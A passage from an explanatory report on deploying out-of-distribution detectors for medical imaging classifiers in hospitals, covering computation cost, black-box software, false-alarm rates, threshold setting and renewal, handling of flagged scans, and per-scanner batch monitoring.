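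A distance-based detector runs the model once per image and compares the resulting embedding with stored ones. The time this takes can depend on the size of the embeddings. When Woodland and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance on all the features of one liver model, preparing the calculation took about 2.6 hours and 75.5 gigabytes of storage. After they compressed each embedding to 256 numbers, scoring all 27 test scans took under three seconds. Nearest-neighbour distance took less than a second even without compression.

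An ensemble of five networks needs five runs, fewer than seven, but someone has to train the four extra networks, which is impractical for a hospital that has bought a finished product.

### Software that shows only its output

Augmentation has its clearest practical advantage when software doesn't expose its embeddings or logits, as in the black-box radiology study. If the software returns only a diagnosis, the hospital can't compute MSP either, and label stability is one of the few scores left. If it also returns a probability, the hospital gets MSP without extra runs and should check that augmentation improves on it.

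The software's own processing can cancel out some augmentations. For example, a program that standardises brightness before it runs the network will undo a 10% increase in brightness. The supplier may also charge for each scan, and staff must keep the altered copies out of the patient's record.

The hospital could also pass its scans through a separate, openly available network and measure how far each embedding lies from those of its usual scans. Shu and colleagues used a separate network similarly to measure drift in RAD-DINO. This check would probably catch a misdirected knee film with a single extra run. However, it can only show that a scan is unusual for that hospital, and the supplier may have trained the software on different images. It also doesn't test the purchased software itself, as resubmitting altered scans does.

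### Most alarms may be false

Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans, of which 100 are OOD. A detector that catches 95% of the OOD scans and wrongly flags 20% of the in-distribution scans will raise 95 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, so 4.6% of its 2,075 alarms are correct. Reviewing each alarm for one minute would take almost 35 hours, and the detector would still miss five OOD scans. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of the in-distribution scans while still catching 95 of the 100 OOD scans.

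A threshold that passes 95% of the 9,900 familiar scans produces 495 false alarms with any detector. At the average near-OOD detection rates in OpenMIBOOD, the leading method might also correctly flag 88 unfamiliar scans, and MSP eight. Flagging 5% of all scans at random would catch five.

### Setting and renewing the threshold

Because a threshold may not carry over to another hospital, each site should set its own, using the rule from the second section and, ideally, recent scans from each of its scanners. If a site aims for a 5% false-alarm rate and uses 1,000 scans, the long-run rate will usually fall between 3.7% and 6.4%. With only 100 scans, it could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

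Recent scans will include a few OOD ones, which make the threshold less sensitive. If ten of 1,000 scans are OOD and have the highest scores, a threshold that flags 50 scans flags only 40 of the 990 familiar ones, or 4%. The hospital should also check the classifier's diagnoses on a labelled sample before setting a new threshold, since the new threshold would stop the alarms even if the classifier performed badly on its scans.

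The hospital should repeat the procedure after changing the scanner, protocol or image-processing software. It should also do so after updating the classifier, even if the scans stay the same, because the new network may respond differently to every augmentation. For distance-based detectors, the hospital also needs to recompute the embeddings of the reference scans.

Changing how the software reports confidence can invalidate a threshold even if its diagnoses stay the same. Bernhardt et al. illustrate this with two simulated models that make identical predictions. One reports accurate probabilities, and the other compresses them to between 90% and 100%. Their confidence scores separate correct predictions from errors equally well, with an AUROC of 0.82, but a threshold of 80% would flag many predictions from the first model and none from the second.

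### What happens to a flagged scan

When a scan is flagged, staff can first check for simple causes, such as the wrong body part, a missing label or a failed file conversion. If the scan is suitable, a radiologist should read it without relying on the software's answer. Hiding the answer until after the first reading is safer than adding a warning, because incorrect predictions can mislead even experts. If the software decides which patients a radiologist sees first, a flagged scan also needs a fixed place in the queue, so that an unreliable "normal" result does not move it to the back.

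Unflagged scans still need some checking. Woodland and colleagues describe an earlier liver model whose outlines were clinically acceptable in 96% of test cases. The two scans it outlined poorly showed fluid in the abdomen and a stent, neither of which was in its training data. A doctor who sees mostly good outlines may stop looking for bad ones. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged scans each month would help doctors stay alert to errors and let the hospital estimate how many the detector misses.

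### Single scans or batches?

Whether to monitor individual scans or weekly alarm counts depends on the problem. Two misdirected knee films among 1,000 chest films raise the expected number of alarms from 50 to at most 52, which nobody would notice in a weekly total, so only a detector that judges each scan can catch them. Weekly counts are better suited to problems that may affect many scans slightly, such as a new protocol or a worn X-ray detector.

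Staff should count the alarms for each scanner separately. Suppose a department with 1,000 scans a week normally gets about 50 alarms. If a scanner that produces 100 of those scans went from five alarms to 20, its count would quadruple, but the department's total would rise only to about 65, which might be mistaken for chance variation.

Batch monitoring also needs less computation, because it can use a random sample of scans. With six augmentations, checking 200 scans a week takes 1,400 network runs, which the computer can do overnight. Checking every scan would take 7,000.
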